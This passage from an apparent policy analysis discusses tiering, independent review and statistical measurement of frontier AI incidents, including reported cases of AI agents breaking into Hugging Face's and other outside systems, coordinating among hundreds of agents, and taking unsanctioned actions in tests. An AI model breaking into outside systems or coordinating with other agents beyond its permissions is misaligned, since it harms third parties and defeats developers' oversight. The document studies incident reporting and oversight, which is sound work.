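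A developer should be able to raise an incident's tier at any time without outside review, since it has little reason to exaggerate. To lower the tier, it should have to show an independent reviewer the new evidence that changed the result. The record should keep the earlier tier and the reason for the change, so that outsiders can see whether a developer's first assessments are usually too low.

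New evidence often changes an incident's severity score without changing its tier. Wijk and colleagues revealed a lot about the scale of the attack on Hugging Face when they reported in late August that about 700 agents had joined it. But the break-in would already have been Tier 1 on 20 July, because OpenAI knew by then that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

Victims would find it easier to open a case if they could identify an agent's developer. GovAI recommends more reliable agent attribution and rules on which data developers must preserve. Covino and colleagues propose persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that interact with critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a system may hide or discard its identifier, so logs preserved by the developer would probably help more in the worst cases.

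### Why companies may classify low

A company that assigns its own tiers has reasons to prefer a less severe one, since a Tier 1 event brings an investigation, bad press and possibly lawsuits. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini intrusions, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

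Existing law does little to offset this. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime statute requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. When an AI system acts by itself, it is hard to identify anyone who had that intention.

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty for misclassification would have to be. Let *A* be what a company saves by avoiding a Tier 1 classification, *q* the chance that an auditor discovers the misclassification, and *P* the penalty. Classifying low pays whenever

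*A* > *q* × *P*.

The computing credits for the Hugging Face review were worth about $400,000. If a company saved that amount by classifying an incident too low and faced a penalty of $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, it would gain on average unless the chance of discovery was at least 40%. The saving could be much larger, because the $400,000 excludes staff time and damage to the company's reputation. If the saving exceeded $1 million, the maximum penalty would not remove the incentive even if auditors caught every case.

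IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and regulator-approved auditors to help detect it. It also suggests safe harbours, which would make honest reporting less risky for companies. A safe harbour should cover the report but leave victims free to seek compensation for the event itself. Otherwise a company could use a prompt report to escape responsibility for serious damage.

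Some low classifications would be honest mistakes. Engineers who see agents break small rules every day may start to treat an important warning sign as routine. Fixed triggers help because staff only have to establish whether an agent entered an outside system, not how serious the entry was.

### Independent review and what it costs

Outside reviewers can correct both kinds of error, but doing so took a lot of work in the Hugging Face review. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They returned once to clarify how OpenAI had constructed the datasets, and again to work with a more complete set of transcripts. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name.

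The team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI allowed the team to publish only 30 direct excerpts from the models' raw reasoning. The review did not include checking OpenAI's own report. A review under these limits could reliably confirm that agents had entered Hugging Face, which would be enough to assign the tier, but it was less suited to establishing why OpenAI had failed to stop them.

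METR's review of Anthropic's incidents has broader terms. According to Anthropic, the initial agreement lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the reviewers. Access like this makes a review more useful, but it also makes the review more expensive and exposes more of the company's secrets.

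The number of qualified reviewers may be a tighter limit than money. If the industry had ten Tier 1 events a year and each review took one team eight weeks, the work would fill

10 × 8 = 80 team-weeks,

which is more than one team can do in a year. METR has already taken on incidents at two of the largest developers. It accepts no payment for such reviews, but it does accept free computing credits, and it acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies. A public investigator with its own budget and legal powers would depend less on their goodwill, although it would need staff with the same rare skills.

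Splitting the review into two stages would save effort. The first stage could confirm the tier, and a longer second stage could look for causes. Events below Tier 1 would not need the second stage. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but thinks narrower initial investigations could establish basic facts sooner.

Reviewing only Tier 1 events would let a company avoid review by classifying events as Tier 2. Random checks of the lower tiers would mostly close this gap. Suppose a company records 200 lower-tier events in a year, and ten of them should have been Tier 1. A reviewer who checks 20 at random would miss all ten about a third of the time. Checking 60 would reduce that chance to about 3%.

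These checks could fit into commitments that companies have already made. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. California officials also have to decide how to triage the information they receive. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists this decision among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

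### What a count can say about rare events

Once reviewers have confirmed the tiers, a developer may still have very few Tier 1 events, or none. Statisticians have a simple method for the second case, known as the rule of three. If no event occurs in *n* comparable periods, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

3 ÷ *n* events per period.

The formula estimates how high the true rate could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning that it had less than a 5% chance of occurring. If events happen independently at an average rate of *r* per period, the chance of none in *n* periods is e^(−*rn*). This equals 5% when *rn* ≈ 3, so *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

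A developer with no Tier 1 event in 12 months has a 95% upper bound on its event rate of 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 a month, or three a year. One clean year is weak evidence of safety, since a developer that averaged three events a year would have a clean year about one time in 20. A developer would need 30 clean years to show with the same confidence that its rate was below one event in ten years.

Pooling data from five companies would shorten the wait for 30 developer-years to six years, but the result would be an average and could hide one dangerous company among four careful ones.

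The periods must also be comparable, and in AI they rarely are. A developer may release several more capable models within a year, give its agents new permissions and run many more of them. A clean record from 2024 is weak evidence about how safe agents are once they can find unknown software flaws. API can use years of data because refineries change slowly, but an AI developer's old records may become irrelevant before there are enough of them to be informative.

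Undetected events weaken the result further. If monitoring finds a share *s* of all events, the bound becomes

3 ÷ (*n* × *s*).

Anthropic's first search found three of the four intrusions it now knows about, or 75%. At that detection rate, a year with no detected events would give an upper bound of four events a year instead of three. The true detection rate could be lower, because both searches may have missed other intrusions.

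Small counts are just as unreliable for ranking companies. Suppose one developer has three Tier 1 events in a year and another has one. If both had the same underlying rate, four events would split at least that unevenly about 63% of the time (10 of 16 equally likely outcomes). A newspaper could report that the first company was three times as dangerous when the difference was due to chance.

Gomez and colleagues similarly argue, about monitoring continuing harms, that too few AI incidents have been recorded for meaningful baselines, and that reliable baselines will need sustained data collection and probably pooling across developers. Tier 2 events could help, since there should be more of them. But they can only substitute for Tier 1 events if companies classify them consistently and if the two tend to rise and fall together, which nobody has tested for AI.

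### What could replace hours worked

RP 754 divides the number of events by hours worked. That denominator is a poor fit for AI developers because a few engineers can start tens of thousands of agents. No single replacement fits every kind of event.

| Denominator | Events it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-years | Theft of weights | Treats small and large developers alike |
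| Evaluation runs | Escapes during tests | Runs differ greatly in risk |
| Conversations with users | Hazardous help | Harmless conversations dilute the rate |
| Agent-hours | Agent actions against outsiders | A faster agent can do more in an hour |
| Computing power used to run models | Comparisons of overall activity | Does not distinguish risky work from safe work |

Evaluation runs are a convenient denominator for incident rates because developers already record them, but rates from different tests may not be comparable. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. It also reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5. The second rate is about 4,900 times the first, but this doesn't measure how much more dangerous the model was, because the institute deliberately allowed internet access and its figure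 includes actions less serious than a break-in.

A developer could also lower its rate by choosing a broader denominator. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 transcripts. After the broader search, the company had found four in roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 even though the number of known incidents had risen. Anthropic did not present this as an improvement, but a company that wanted a better score could add millions of harmless runs.

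Runs are also not independent when agents communicate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries and divided up the work, so their runs were not hundreds of separate tests of OpenAI's barriers. Counting each run as a separate period in the rule of three would give far too much confidence. A group of agents that can exchange messages should count as one trial.

For agent actions, the best replacement for staff hours is probably agent-hours, with restrictions. Only time in which a High or Critical model can run code or reach a network would count, whether customers or the developer's own staff were using it. The formula would be

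rate = (number of Tier 1 events × 1,000,000) ÷ qualifying agent-hours.

A developer with two events in 40 million qualifying hours would have a rate of 0.05 per million hours. Qualifying hours should include only time when the model was generating output or running commands, because otherwise the developer could lower its rate by leaving agents idle.

An agent-hour will also change in meaning as models become faster, because an agent that works ten times as quickly has ten times as many chances to do damage in an hour. Computing power would reflect some of that extra activity and be expensive to inflate, but it would rise if a company switched to a less efficient model that did the same work. Reporting both figures would help reviewers notice when a rate had changed only because of a change in technology.

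Companies may not want to publish either number. Wijk and colleagues disclose that OpenAI redacted some quantitative details about the length of its agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face review to protect its intellectual property. An auditor could check the hours and computing power in private and publish only the resulting rate and its upper bound. The public should still see the number of Tier 1 events, because there are so few that a rate alone could make one very serious failure look negligible.
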